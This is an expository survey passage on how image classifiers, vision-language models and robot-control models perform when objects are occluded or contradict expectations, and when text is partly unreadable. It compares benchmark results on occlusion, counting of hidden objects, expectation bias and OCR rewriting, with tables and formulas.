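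These results look very different from those of the 2019 study of people and models under extreme occlusion, in which people clearly beat the models on heavily hidden vehicles. Kassaw and colleagues object that the earlier study used only 500 test pictures, five vehicle classes, mostly unrealistic artificial cover, and models that were already old, such as AlexNet and VGG. The age of the models seems to account for much of the difference. In Kassaw and colleagues' own tests, VGG-16 trailed people by 25 points at the heaviest level of occlusion in IRUO, so testing only VGG would again have shown a wide gap.

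IRUO doesn't distinguish objects hidden by something of the same kind from objects hidden by something of a different kind. If one zebra stands in front of another, a model can give the correct label, "zebra," without recognizing the hidden one.

### Whether artificial masks can replace real cover

Pictures of objects that are partly hidden in real scenes take a lot of work to collect and label, so it would help if artificial cover gave the same results as real cover. Kassaw and colleagues tested this by adding five kinds of artificial cover to clear IRUO pictures: white boxes, black boxes, boxes of random noise, zebra-striped boxes, and objects pasted in from other photographs. They then ranked 14 model configurations on each kind and on real cover.

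The rankings were similar. In a Friedman test, the probability that random rankings would agree at least this closely was about 5 in 10 billion for light occlusion and 5 in a billion for heavy occlusion. But this shows only that the rankings have something in common. ViT-B ranked eighth of 14 under light real cover and last under all five kinds of artificial cover, so anyone using artificial masks to choose a model would have badly underrated it.

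The accuracies differed much more than the rankings. The following percentages are for the full test set with more than half of the object hidden.

| Model | Real cover | Black boxes | Pasted objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B with Mixup | 59.7 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 46.8 | 54.0 | 41.3 |
| ViT-B | 47.7 | 25.8 | 35.4 |

For the best model, black boxes failed to reproduce most of the accuracy loss that real occlusion causes. This is probably partly because the masked pictures were clear to begin with, whereas really occluded objects tend to be in crowded scenes and are often small or blurred. Swin-B with Mixup scored 59.7 percent on the full set at this level but 77.2 percent on the pictures for the human test, which had been filtered for blur and size. The human test also gave every class equal weight, so the filter may not explain the whole difference.

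Masks are therefore useful for comparing two versions of a model, or for finding out whether a particular kind of cover causes errors. They can't provide a deployed system's error rate, because that depends on how often each kind of cover occurs where the system operates, which can't be learned from a mask generator. A deployed system also has to find the object first, while IRUO's pictures are already centered on it. A moving camera, however, gets many views of the same object, and a mask experiment on single photographs doesn't measure the benefit of those extra views.

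### Solid and scattered cover

Kassaw and colleagues drew their finding about scattered, or diffuse, cover from two experiments, each with only five people and about 250 pictures. In one, they hid objects behind solid gray boxes, grids or slanted lines. With 70 to 90 percent of the object hidden, Swin came close to people with the boxes, but the grids and lines lowered its score by about 9 points more than the boxes did. In the other, they varied the size of the covering pieces from 1 to 16 pixels while keeping the hidden area the same. Swin fell furthest behind people when the pieces were 4 pixels or smaller. Swin's patches are typically 4 pixels wide, which fits the idea that small pieces contaminate nearly every patch.

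van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, found the same pattern in versions of the image-and-text model CLIP. They collected about 50 photographs for each of 18 military vehicles and covered the pictures in gray, in steps of 5 percent from nothing to everything. The scattered covers imitated snow, with dots of 1 to 3 pixels, and rain, with short streaks. The solid ones included an edge that slides across the picture and a set of six vertical bars.

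Their measure of robustness is the area under the curve of accuracy against covered area, divided by the accuracy on clear pictures. With accuracies $A_0, A_1, \ldots, A_n$ at the successive steps, it is

$$\text{NAUC} = \frac{1}{A_0}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\frac{A_i + A_{i+1}}{2}.$$

A model would score 100 percent if it never lost accuracy, but no real model can do this because none of the picture is left at the last step.

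| Model | Accuracy, clear pictures | NAUC, snow | NAUC, rain | NAUC, sliding edge | NAUC, bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, convolutional (RN50x4) | 34.8% | 38.2% | 32.6% | 72.2% | 50.0% |
| CLIP, transformer (ViT-B/16) | 34.8% | 60.0% | 54.7% | 74.8% | 54.5% |
| PE-Core, transformer (ViT-L/14) | 81.0% | 60.4% | 62.2% | 78.8% | 81.1% |

At around 80 percent cover, PE-Core lost 22 points of accuracy on vehicles behind solid bars and 60 points on vehicles behind rain. The bars leave whole strips of the vehicle visible, while the rain leaves hardly any region intact.

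The patch explanation can't be complete, because the convolutional model has no patches of that kind and suffered more from snow and rain than the transformer with the same accuracy on clear pictures. van Woerden and colleagues suggest that the problem is local processing in general. Both designs start from small neighborhoods, and scattered cover spoils most of them. A transformer can compare distant parts of the picture from the first layer, while a convolutional network combines information from the whole picture only in its deeper layers, when the damage is harder to separate out. With a solid cover, the two models were nearly equal on the sliding edge, so an experiment with only this mask would have missed the difference between them.

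When an object moves behind leaves, different parts of it show in different frames, so a video can reveal more of it than a single picture. Pflugfelder, Lindenbaum and Cremers (2026), in *Towards Reconstructing and Recognizing Objects behind Fragmented Occlusion using Video*, shift the frames so that the object stays in one place and then average them. The object becomes clearer, while the leaves, which no longer line up, blur away. The object's motion isn't given in advance, so the program searches for the shift that gives the averaged picture the most contrast, since a wrong shift blurs everything.

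In synthetic videos with about 90 percent of the view covered, 84 percent of the object was visible in at least one frame of an average 26-frame sequence. Feeding the averaged picture to an ordinary classifier cut its error rate by 68 percent at that level of coverage. The method assumes that the object moves in a nearly straight line at a constant distance, and it can't help with dirt on a sign, because the dirt moves with it.

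### Training and design remedies

The easiest remedy is to hide parts of the pictures during training, so that a model can't rely on any single part. Cutout covers a square of the picture with a plain box. CutMix pastes in a square from another picture and divides the label between the two in proportion to their areas, so if a quarter of the result comes from a cat picture, its label is one quarter "cat". Mixup blends two whole pictures, like a double exposure.

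Training on erased or mixed images helps little when the occlusion is real. On the full IRUO set with more than half of the object hidden, Mixup changed Swin's accuracy from 59.4 to 59.7 percent and CutMix lowered it to 58.1. For ResNeXt, both methods lowered accuracy slightly. Such training may teach a model to use an object's parts, as its inventors hoped, but it seems to add little to what large-scale training already provides.

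Training on partly covered pictures helps more when the covers resemble those in the test. King and colleagues trained three versions of a small ResNet on 64-pixel photographs, one with no boxes, one with black boxes and one with boxes in colors taken from each picture. On test pictures with colored boxes, accuracy was 61.6 percent for the version trained without boxes, 62.3 for black boxes and 65.7 for colored ones. On clear pictures, the three scored 65.5, 66.6 and 66.9 percent, with overlapping uncertainty ranges. A sign reader trained with black boxes may therefore still misread signs covered by leaves.

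Ordinary training on a new task can reduce robustness. van Woerden and colleagues took a CLIP model that recognized 55.6 percent of the clear vehicle pictures and trained only a new final layer for it. Its accuracy on clear pictures rose to 84.0 percent, but with simulated snow over 30 percent of the picture its accuracy was 43.1 percent, compared with 49.1 percent for the original model. Retraining the whole model raised accuracy on clear pictures to 93.3 percent. Accuracy at each level of cover is what matters to a user, and this version was at least about as accurate as the original at every level of snow. Its NAUC for snow was lower, 44.5 against 54.0 percent, because that measure divides by the accuracy on clear pictures.

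Compositional networks model occlusion explicitly. The layers of a convolutional network first compute a list of numbers for each position in the picture. The method groups similar lists into clusters, which tend to correspond to parts such as a wheel or a window. For each class, it then learns which clusters to expect at which positions. In a new picture, the network scores every position twice, once as part of the object and once as part of something in front of it, and keeps the better score. A covered wheel therefore lowers the score for "car" only slightly.

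The idea had worked on vehicles, but on IRUO CompositionalNet came last at both levels of real occlusion, 11 points behind VGG-16 when more than half of the object was hidden. Kassaw and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's greater variety of scenes and classes. That seems plausible, since the position of a monkey's arms varies more than that of a car's wheels. But CompositionalNet was also the least accurate model, or nearly so, on unoccluded images, so occlusion alone doesn't explain its poor results.

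A more recent approach uses diffusion models, which generate images by gradually turning noise into a picture. In *D-Feat Occlusions*, Mallick, Dong and colleagues (2025) treat the pixels of the covering object as missing and use a diffusion model to supply what might be behind it. They either train a classifier on the filled-in images or pass the diffusion model's internal features to the classifier. They report that this makes both transformers and convolutional networks more robust to simulated and real occlusion.

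Filling in a picture adds no evidence about the object, though. Given the half-covered digit from the earlier example, a generator will paint either a 3 or an 8, based on what is common in its training pictures. The completed digit looks clear, and a later check that examines only the completed picture cannot detect that half of it is a guess. Averaging video frames avoids this problem because every pixel comes from the camera.

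### Whether models make human errors

A model can match people's accuracy and still make different mistakes. *Evaluating model-to-human alignment on image occlusion* (Tousi, Al-Tahan and colleagues, 2025) compared 27 people with 24 models on photographs covered by circular masks that left 7 to 100 percent of the picture visible. Each photograph belonged to one of 16 categories, such as dog or car, and people saw it for a fifth of a second.

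Several models were more accurate than people on the covered pictures. Most of these models, like CLIP, had learned from pictures paired with text. The study calls them vision-language models, though here they only choose among labels and don't write answers. One model trained on more than 100 million pictures without text was also more accurate than people, so the amount of training data may matter as much as the text.

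To compare the errors, the researchers counted how often people and models mistook each category for each of the others, then correlated the models' counts with the people's. The two best models agreed with people about half as much as people agreed with one another. The text-trained models tended to confuse similar things, such as dogs with bears or trucks with cars. Many models trained only on pictures repeatedly labeled images "clock" or "bottle", apparently because the circular masks look a little like those objects.

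A context check can reject a clock in the middle of a motorway more easily than a truck misread as a car. The better models in this experiment made fewer errors, but their errors were more like the ones such a check misses. However, the masks themselves caused the odd "clock" answers, so real dirt might produce fewer absurd errors even in the weaker models.

IRUO allows a cruder comparison of how wrong the answers were. Kassaw and colleagues rescored them after merging similar classes, so that calling a parrot a bird no longer counted as wrong. The gap between Swin and people stayed about the same, which suggests that Swin's errors were not much further from the right answer than people's.

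The time people have to look affects whether they outperform models. IRUO's participants had about an hour for 200 pictures, or about 18 seconds each, and did slightly better than the best model. In the other experiment, participants did worse than the models, but they had only a fifth of a second per picture, which leaves little time to work out what a hidden part might be. Drivers typically have somewhere between these two times, so neither experiment shows whether they would do better than a model.

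Line color had only a small effect on people's accuracy. In the experiment by King and colleagues, 165 participants saw a covered object and then an uncovered one for 150 milliseconds each and judged whether the two objects were of the same kind. They were right 93.0 percent of the time without lines, 87.4 percent with black lines, 87.1 percent with lines in the object's color and 85.5 percent with lines in a scene color. Among the three line colors, only the difference between black and scene colors was statistically significant. The models had a harder task, with 1,000 labels, so the order of the colors can be compared between people and models, but the percentages can't.

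### Questions about covered pictures

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open models that answer questions about pictures in text. The models had 4 to 30 billion parameters and were given multiple-choice questions about pictures distorted in 49 ways. Three of the distortions were masks that covered part of the picture: one in the center, one at a random position and one in the form of a grid. The questions were general and not specifically about counting hidden objects or reading covered text.

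Masks lowered scores less than some changes that people would hardly notice. On MMBench, a set of questions that depend strongly on the picture, the largest central mask lowered Molmo2-4B's score by 9.0 points, while enlarging the picture sixfold by interpolation lowered it by 33.1 points. A random mask over 5 percent of the picture lowered the scores of two of the models by 1.2 points each.

These losses make the models look more robust than they may be, since the mask often misses whatever the question is about. Many questions can also be answered without looking. With no picture at all, the nine models in the main comparison still got about 41 percent of MMBench right on average. Saxena and colleagues therefore divide each loss by the benefit that the model gets from having the picture:

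$$\text{relative error} = \frac{\text{accuracy on clear pictures} - \text{accuracy on covered pictures}}{\text{accuracy on clear pictures} - \text{accuracy without pictures}}.$$

On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions, the densest grid mask lowered Qwen3-VL-30B's accuracy by 7.4 points. The unmasked picture had raised the model's accuracy by only 17.0 points, so the mask removed about 44 percent of that benefit. A small loss of accuracy can mean that a model sees well through the gaps in the mask, or that it was hardly using the picture.

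### Robots that can't see what they should grasp

When a robot acts on what it sees, a small error in position can make it fail its task. *LIBERO-Occ* tests this for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. The benchmark contains 2,000 simulated tasks, such as putting a bowl in a drawer. A program placed an extra object between the camera and something the robot needed. It then replayed a successful demonstration in the altered scene and kept only the tasks in which the same movements still worked. This ensured that the extra object didn't make the task physically impossible.

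The table shows the percentage of tasks that each model completed with only the main camera.

| Model | Original tasks | With occlusion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.75 | 47.95 |
| OpenVLA | 92.65 | 40.65 |
| π-0.5 | 90.00 | 40.55 |
| π-0 | 89.25 | 49.30 |
| UniVLA | 88.25 | 57.10 |

Occlusion changed the ranking of the five models. OpenVLA-OFT was the best on the original tasks but only third with occlusion, while UniVLA went from last to first. In IRUO, accuracy on clear pictures was a good guide to accuracy on covered ones, but here, someone who chose the model with the best original score would not have got the best one for occluded tasks. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they test very different abilities, but they show that IRUO's finding doesn't hold in general.

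UniVLA completed 82 percent of the tasks when the cover hid the destination, but only 48 percent when it hid the object to pick up and 28 percent when it hid both. Gripping a bowl requires more precision than putting it in a drawer, where it can land anywhere.

A second camera on the robot's wrist raised success rates by 2 to 8 percentage points on the original tasks and by 22 to 46 points on those with occlusion. For robots without a second camera, the benchmark paper proposes a model that generates the wrist view from the main picture and then acts on both. This model completed 65 percent of the occluded tasks with the generated view and 74 percent with a real one. The generated view thus made up for part of the missing camera, but the paper warns that it may be wrong when the main picture contains very little evidence. These tests all took place in simulation, without the sensor noise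 and variety of objects that a real robot faces.

### Confidence scores under occlusion

A robot or a car could avoid some of these failures by stopping when it is unsure, provided that its confidence falls when its accuracy does. A model is calibrated if the two match, so that 80 percent of the readings with 80 percent confidence are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. It sorts $n$ readings into groups by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence over the groups, weighted by their size $n_b$:

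$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|.$$

Little of the experimental work on occlusion measures model confidence. The studies of IRUO, CLIP on military vehicles, circular masks and VLM-RobustBench all score answers as right or wrong and don't report how confident the models were. Their accuracies can still be used to estimate how much confidence would have to change. Swin-B with Mixup's accuracy fell from 94.0 percent on clear IRUO pictures to 77.2 percent on heavily covered ones. If the model was calibrated on the clear pictures, its average confidence would have to drop by about 17 points to stay calibrated.

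Ordinary training does not ensure such a drop. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides all of a classifier's raw scores by a constant $T$ before the softmax formula turns them into shares. The taped sign from the earlier example had raw scores of 3, 2 and 0. With $T = 2$, the classifier would still read it as 85, but its confidence would be 55 percent instead of 71 percent. But if an engineer chooses $T$ using clear signs, the value suits clear signs, and the classifier applies the same value to muddy ones. Temperature scaling also never changes which label ranks first.

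The repeated "clock" answers suggest that a cover that looks like another object can raise the score for a wrong label, so confidence might go up as more of the true object is hidden. Zhang's examples of confident errors don't show how confidence varies with how much of an object is hidden.

A poorly calibrated confidence score can still help a system decide when to abstain. If readings of covered signs get 90 percent confidence and readings of clear ones get 99, a threshold of 95 percent separates them, even if only 70 percent of the covered-sign readings are right. But an engineer can only find that threshold by testing on covered signs. A threshold chosen on clean pictures to keep errors below 10 percent might be 90 percent, which would accept every reading of a covered sign.

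## Experiments on context and common sense

A reader can use context in several ways. It can use the surroundings to recognize an object, such as a dark blob beside a keyboard that is probably a mouse. It can detect an object that doesn't belong, such as a 100 km/h sign in a parking lot. It can also infer what is hidden. If rolls fill a tray in neat rows and a cloth covers one corner, there are probably rolls under the cloth.

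These abilities can conflict. A reader that relies heavily on the surroundings will name many half-hidden objects correctly, but it may also mistake an out-of-place object for one that belongs there. A high score on one kind of test therefore doesn't imply common sense in general.

### Familiar objects in unfamiliar places

In classic experiments from 1982, the psychologist Irving Biederman and his colleagues showed people drawings of scenes for a fraction of a second and asked whether a named object had been at a marked position. In some drawings the object broke an expected relation, such as a fire hydrant on top of a mailbox. People missed these objects more often than objects in their usual places. They can recognize objects out of context but need more time, as Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) note in *The Elephant in the Room*.

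Their own experiment tested object detectors, programs that draw a box around each object in a picture and label it. They cut an object out of one photograph, pasted it into another at many positions, and ran the detector each time. When they pasted an elephant into a living room, a leading detector of the time often missed the elephant and once labeled it a chair. At some positions of the elephant, the detector also no longer found a cup or a book, and at one it labeled a chair as a couch.

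To measure the effect, Rosenfeld and colleagues moved pasted objects across 29 pictures in small steps. They counted a position as affected if the detector's boxes for the original objects overlapped by less than half, on average, with its boxes from before the object was pasted in. This happened at 20.6 percent of all positions, but at only 4.5 percent when they left out positions where the pasted object covered part of an original one. Most of the disturbance therefore seems to have come from occlusion, and a smaller part from the presence of something odd.

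One example suggests that pixels far from an object can affect its label. A detector labeled a partly visible cat as a zebra. The label stayed wrong when the researchers blanked everything outside the box around the cat, but returned to "cat" when they also blanked the other pixels inside the box. When they then filled the area outside the box with random noise, the label became "dog". Detectors use the pixels around an object as well as the object itself, which can help them identify it but can also cause errors. Pasted cutouts also have unnaturally sharp edges, so a real elephant might cause less confusion.

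Some of the wrong labels fitted their surroundings. When the researchers copied an object within the same photograph, the foot of a cow near a television was labelled a "remote", and a partly covered plant near a person's hand was labelled a handbag or a cup. A check of whether a label suits the scene would probably accept these.

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, studied the effect of surroundings without pasting objects into pictures. They used 57,868 pictures from 20 camera traps in the American Southwest. Camera traps are fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion, so the background at each one hardly changes. They trained a classifier to name 15 kinds of animal in pictures from ten of the locations, then tested it on pictures from the same locations on other days and from nine new locations.

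| Pictures | Error at familiar locations | Error at new locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% |

Cropping more than halved the error, but the classifier still made over twice as many errors at new locations as at familiar ones. The mix of species was similar, so it probably doesn't explain the gap. The background may not explain all of it either, since some cameras used infrared and others a white flash.

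In Bayesian terms, the classifier had learned priors that held at one camera but not at the next. Such priors help at a familiar camera, for instance when a bush hides half of a coyote, but they become a problem when someone measures accuracy there and expects the same elsewhere. Researchers still use these photographs to study the effects of changing location, for example in *WildIng* (2026).

### Counting objects behind a cover

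A model can often name a half-hidden object without working out what the hidden half looks like, so naming is a poor test of whether it can infer the hidden part. In *CAPTURE*, Pothiraj, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025) used counting instead. They used a black box to cover some of the objects in photographs of regular patterns, such as cans in a grid. They then asked vision-language models to count all the objects, including the hidden ones, assuming the pattern continued behind the box.

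There are 924 photographs, with an average of 61 objects, 14 of them behind the box. Another 1,250 computer-generated pictures show 5 to 15 dots or squares, with an average of 2.7 behind the box. If the true total is $t$ and the model answers $a$, its percentage error on that picture is

$$100\cdot\frac{|t-a|}{t+a},$$

and its score is the average over all pictures.

Given a picture of 20 bread rolls, GPT-4o inferred a 4-by-4 grid and answered 16, an error of 4/36, or 11 percent. A response without a usable number counts as a 100 percent error.

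| Model | Photographs, no box | Photographs, with box | Generated, no box | Generated, with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.34 | 14.75 | 5.90 | 9.71 |
| Qwen2-VL | 18.96 | 29.33 | 6.63 | 11.74 |
| Molmo | 25.90 | 32.49 | 8.40 | 17.73 |
| InternVL2 | 26.17 | 32.90 | 16.44 | 17.57 |
| Average | 21.09 | 27.37 | 9.34 | 14.19 |

People found the task easy. On a sample of 100 covered pictures of each type, three students had errors of 3.79 percent for photographs and 0.92 percent for generated pictures. The models averaged 26.83 and 15.00 percent on the same samples.

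Every model did worse with the box, but most of the error was present without it. Much of the apparent failure to understand hidden objects is therefore a failure to count visible ones. The scores on the generated pictures are also less impressive than they look. If all totals from 5 to 15 are equally common, always answering 10 gives an error of about 14 percent, which matches the four models' average with the box, though GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL did better.

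Most of the models favored certain numbers. GPT-4o gave 8, 9, 10 and 12 too often, while InternVL2 and Qwen2-VL overused 5 and 10. These numbers are common in daily life, so a plausibility check would be unlikely to reject them.

To separate counting from completion, Pothiraj and colleagues gave three of the models the positions of objects as text, along with the covered photograph.

| Information given | GPT-4o | Qwen2-VL | InternVL2 | Average |
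|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 14.75 | 29.33 | 32.90 | 25.66 |
| Plus positions of visible objects | 9.20 | 17.70 | 25.13 | 17.34 |
| Plus positions of all objects | 2.93 | 9.62 | 17.48 | 10.01 |

Giving the models the positions of the visible objects lowered the average error by 8.3 points. The models no longer had to find those objects but still had to infer the hidden ones, so the drop is a rough measure of the error in detecting visible objects. Giving them the positions of all objects lowered the error by another 7.3 points, which is roughly the error from inferring what the box hides. The remaining 10 points of error came from miscounting, since the models only had to count the entries in a list. This split is approximate because a list of visible positions also makes the pattern easier to work out.

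The models had more trouble counting hidden objects than recognizing the pattern. Given a choice of rectangle, triangle or circle, they picked the right one for 69 percent of the generated pictures in which objects were covered. But when they had to count only the hidden objects in the photographs, their average error was 58 percent. To count the hidden cans, a model has to recognize the grid and also work out how many places in it the box covers.

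Having an image generator paint over the box helped little. The average error of the three models fell from 25.66 to 23.22 percent, but GPT-4o's error rose slightly. The generator sometimes continued the pattern wrongly.

CountGD, a specialized program that counts only visible objects, beat all four models. On 149 of the photographs, its error rose from 3.15 percent without the box to 10.34 percent with it. When the researchers gave its count to the vision-language models as a starting point, the models improved, but overall the combination still did worse than CountGD alone. At least for these 2024 models, trying to infer the hidden objects led to larger errors than leaving them out.

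Arib, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Through Occlusion*, extended CountGD to estimate hidden objects too. Their program, CountOCC, receives a map of the covered area, discards the network's internal description of that area, and builds a new one from the visible areas and a description of the target, such as "car" plus a few examples. During training, a second network processes the same picture without the cover, and the program learns to make its reconstruction match what that network computes.

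On a new test set with covers added to many kinds of scene, CountOCC miscounted by an average of 11.42 objects per picture, compared with 14.42 for CountGD. On covered pictures of parked cars, it roughly halved CountGD's average error. On the CAPTURE photographs, the average error fell by 29 percent, but a measure that gives large errors more weight barely changed, from 41.62 to 41.31, so CountOCC still made some very large errors there.

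The comparison favors CountOCC because CountGD wasn't trained to count hidden objects. A street camera also doesn't provide a map of what is blocking its view. When objects lie in an irregular heap, even a system with perfect common sense can only estimate how many are out of sight.

### When expectation replaces the picture

The pattern in a CAPTURE picture is a reliable guide to what the box hides. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) made pictures that contradict the usual expectation and leave the evidence uncovered. For example, they added a fifth leg to a dog or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. They then asked neutral questions, such as how many legs the animal has.

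Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. They answered 17.05 percent of the questions about the altered pictures correctly on average, and 75.70 percent of their answers matched the usual fact or pattern. For 91 animals with an extra leg, they were right 2.12 percent of the time.

People made the same mistake when they looked only briefly. Vo and colleagues showed 78 participants ten animals each, half of them altered, for different lengths of time.

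| Viewing time | Correct count, altered animals | Usual count given instead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 50.00% | 34.44% |
| 0.5 seconds | 70.00% | 17.50% |
| 1 second | 82.86% | 14.29% |
| 2 seconds | 93.75% | 5.00% |

People could correct their first impression in two seconds. Asking the models to double-check their answers raised their average on the whole test by only 2.7 points.

The models were also poor at noticing that something was wrong. Asked whether a five-legged animal had four legs, or a similar question about the other subjects, they answered correctly for 25.11 percent of the altered pictures. Another task used grids in which the number of shapes per cell followed a rule except in one cell. The models counted the shapes in the odd cell correctly 22.44 percent of the time, and more than half of their wrong answers were the number that fit the rule. The researchers had invented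 these grids, so the models must have inferred that number from the rest of the picture and not from facts learned in training.

Newer models do better but still have the problem. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 554 pairs of ordinary and altered pictures. With reasoning modes switched off, the models averaged 91.6 percent on the ordinary pictures and 49.5 percent on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9 and 97.5 percent. Sonnet 5 had the best score on ordinary pictures, 96.9 percent, but scored only 47.5 percent on altered ones.

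The models gave the usual count for about two thirds of the pictures with a missing part, compared with 22 to 36 percent of those with an added part. Partial occlusion may be one reason. A horse with three visible legs in an ordinary photograph almost always has a fourth hidden behind them, so a model that answers "four" is usually right, but that answer is wrong when the leg is missing and nothing hides the place where it should be.

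Suppose a plausibility check rejected every count other than the usual one. On the ordinary pictures, it would accept every correct answer and reject every error, because the usual count is correct there. On the altered pictures, it would reject all the correct answers (49.5 percent of the total) and the errors that differ from the usual count (11.4 percent). It would accept the remaining 39.1 percent, which give the usual count and are all wrong. The check's usefulness therefore depends almost entirely on how often something unusual is really there.

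Other results from 2026 vary widely. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports that GPT-5's score fell from 78.3 to 46.7 percent and Claude Sonnet 4's from 70.7 to 46.6 percent when pictures contradicted expectations. Showing the original picture beside the altered one partly helped many models. In a comparison by ByteDance, the Chinese company behind the Seed models, scores on the test by Vo and colleagues ranged from 21.4 to 77.4 percent, and one of the company's own models scored highest. The failure is evidently not inherent in all vision-language models, but the test has been public since 2025, so later models may have learned from similar pictures.

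### Missing knowledge, weak evidence or poor weighting

Researchers disagree about what these models lack. Bayes' rule helps separate the explanations. A model that lacks knowledge of the world has the wrong priors. A model with weak vision gets little evidence from the picture, so the candidate readings look about equally likely. A model might also have good priors and good evidence but give the priors too much weight.

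Models clearly lack some knowledge. WorldVQA tests whether they can name things in pictures, including obscure species and cultural objects. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 47.4 percent and GPT-5.2 scored 28 percent, according to The Decoder's *Best multimodal models still can't crack 50 percent*. Pothiraj and colleagues also think the models they tested partly lack a "world model", an internal picture of how a scene continues out of sight.

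Missing knowledge can't easily explain the errors about dogs and logos, though, since the models gave perfect answers for the unaltered versions. In the tests by Vo and colleagues, GPT-5 got 5 percent of the altered animals right. Moondream-2B, a small model that answers by pointing to each item and counting the points, got 74 percent, and it seems unlikely to know more about animals than GPT-5.

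Part of the evidence that models have weak vision comes from tasks that need almost no knowledge. On BabyVision, a set of basic visual puzzles, three-year-olds score about 40 percent, Gemini 3 Pro about 45 percent and twelve-year-olds about 88 percent, according to a chart in The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*. Most of the other models did worse than the three-year-olds. Models also did better on CAPTURE when they were given the positions of the visible objects, which again suggests that their vision is weak.

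Vo and colleagues checked whether the evidence was present inside a small open model, LLaVA-OneVision-S. They trained a simple classifier to tell four-legged from five-legged animals using the output of the model's image encoder, which turns the picture into numbers. The classifier was right 95.26 percent of the time. A classifier trained on the last layer of the language model still reached 89.08 percent. But the complete model scored 49.71 percent, about the same as guessing, and answered "four" for nearly every five-legged animal.

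This suggests that the evidence was available and the model didn't use it. But the classifier had thousands of training pictures for this one distinction, so it may have found traces too faint for a general model to rely on. Alzahrani and colleagues found similar signs in other models; these paid less attention to the relevant parts when they gave the usual count. Artificially increasing that attention reduced the bias.

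Answering without any evidence is an extreme form of poor weighting. In a test called Phantom-0, researchers asked models 200 questions about pictures without attaching any. The Decoder reports that all the models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, confidently described visual details in more than 60 percent of cases.

Giving the usual answer can be reasonable, because five-legged dogs are so rare that Bayes' rule favors four legs unless the picture is very clear. Alzahrani and colleagues in effect tested whether this explained the errors by warning the models that some pictures were altered and the counts might be unrealistic. If the models had given the usual count only because exceptions are rare, the warning should have changed many of their answers. Average accuracy on the altered pictures rose only 4.3 points, to 53.8 percent.

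A stronger hint from Vo and colleagues had different effects on two models. They showed each model a labeled four-legged animal and a labeled five-legged one, then told it that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.52 to 60.81 percent, which fits poor weighting, although the model may have guessed one leg more than usual. With the same hint, o4-mini gave the usual number for 13 percent of the animals, down from 97 percent, but its accuracy rose only from 0.18 to 8.30 percent. Most of its new answers were also wrong, which points to weak visual evidence. The explanation therefore seems to differ between models, and a remedy that works for one may do little for another.

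Enlarging part of a picture might help with both problems, but a model first has to detect when this is needed. When o4-mini could crop and enlarge the pictures, it did so for only 30 percent of the questions. It answered 52 percent of those correctly, compared with 25 percent overall, though those questions may also have been easier.

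## Experiments on text that is partly unreadable

Conventional optical character recognition (OCR) identifies characters mainly by their shapes. The program finds the lines of text in a picture, moves along each line and scores how well the shape at each position matches each character in a stored set. Some programs also use a dictionary to choose between characters with similar scores, but this rarely changes the reading of a clearly legible character.

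A vision-language model transcribes a page piece by piece, the same way it answers any question. For each possible piece $y_i$ at position $i$, it estimates the probability

$$p(y_i \mid \text{image}, \text{instruction}, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1}).$$

The model writes text in pieces, often whole words or groups of letters, and chooses each piece using both the picture and the text it has already written. When a stain hides part of a word, the picture gives little information about the next piece, so the model relies mostly on the preceding text. It leaves a gap only if its training has made a gap a likely continuation.

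Suppose coffee covers one letter of the customer's name on an invoice and one digit of the total, leaving "Eli?abeth" and "1?4.00". Only "z" and "s" complete a common name. If nine in ten such customers spell it with a "z" (an invented figure), guessing "z" is right 90 percent of the time. Knowing the language doesn't help with the missing digit, so a guess there is right about 10 percent of the time. A model might still return "Elizabeth" and "134.00", with no sign that the first guess is much safer than the second.

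### Legible text that models rewrite

Language can also override characters in plain view. Liu, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *When Semantics Mislead Vision*, edited photographs of signs to change "MOTEL" to "MMOTEL" and "PULL" to "PULLa". Models still answered "MOTEL" and "PULL".

To measure this more widely, the researchers collected 1,730 questions about text with little meaning, such as isolated numbers, incomplete words and rare names. Some questions asked for all the text in a picture and others were multiple choice. People had an F1 score of 96.8, compared with 45.3 for GPT-4o and 48.3 for Qwen2.5-VL, a much smaller open model. The F1 score combines the share of a model's answers that are correct with the share of the correct answers that it finds. Rewriting doesn't account for the whole gap, because the researchers also deliberately included faint and partly covered text.

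Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, isolated the effect better. They altered about 5 percent of the characters in 1,455 documents and printed the result clearly, so that the images contained all the evidence needed to read the text correctly. In one condition they shuffled the inner letters of some English words, turning "standard" into "sdanartd", and classified each system's errors on those words.

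| System | Shuffled words misread | Share of those errors that restored the normal word |
|---|---|---|
| olmOCR-2 (vision-language, built for documents) | 4.81% | 58.63% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B (vision-language) | 3.95% | 31.33% |
| GPT-5.4-mini (vision-language) | 3.37% | 23.99% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (vision-language) | 0.60% | 0% |
| Tesseract (conventional) | 0.69% | 0% |

The paper sometimes describes the last column as a share of all altered words, but its own error rates are inconsistent with that. Multiplying the two columns shows that olmOCR-2 restored about 3 percent of the shuffled words, or roughly one per page. These errors are few, but a proofreader would be unlikely to spot them. Gemini 3 Flash did as well as conventional OCR, so vision-language models don't have to make this error.

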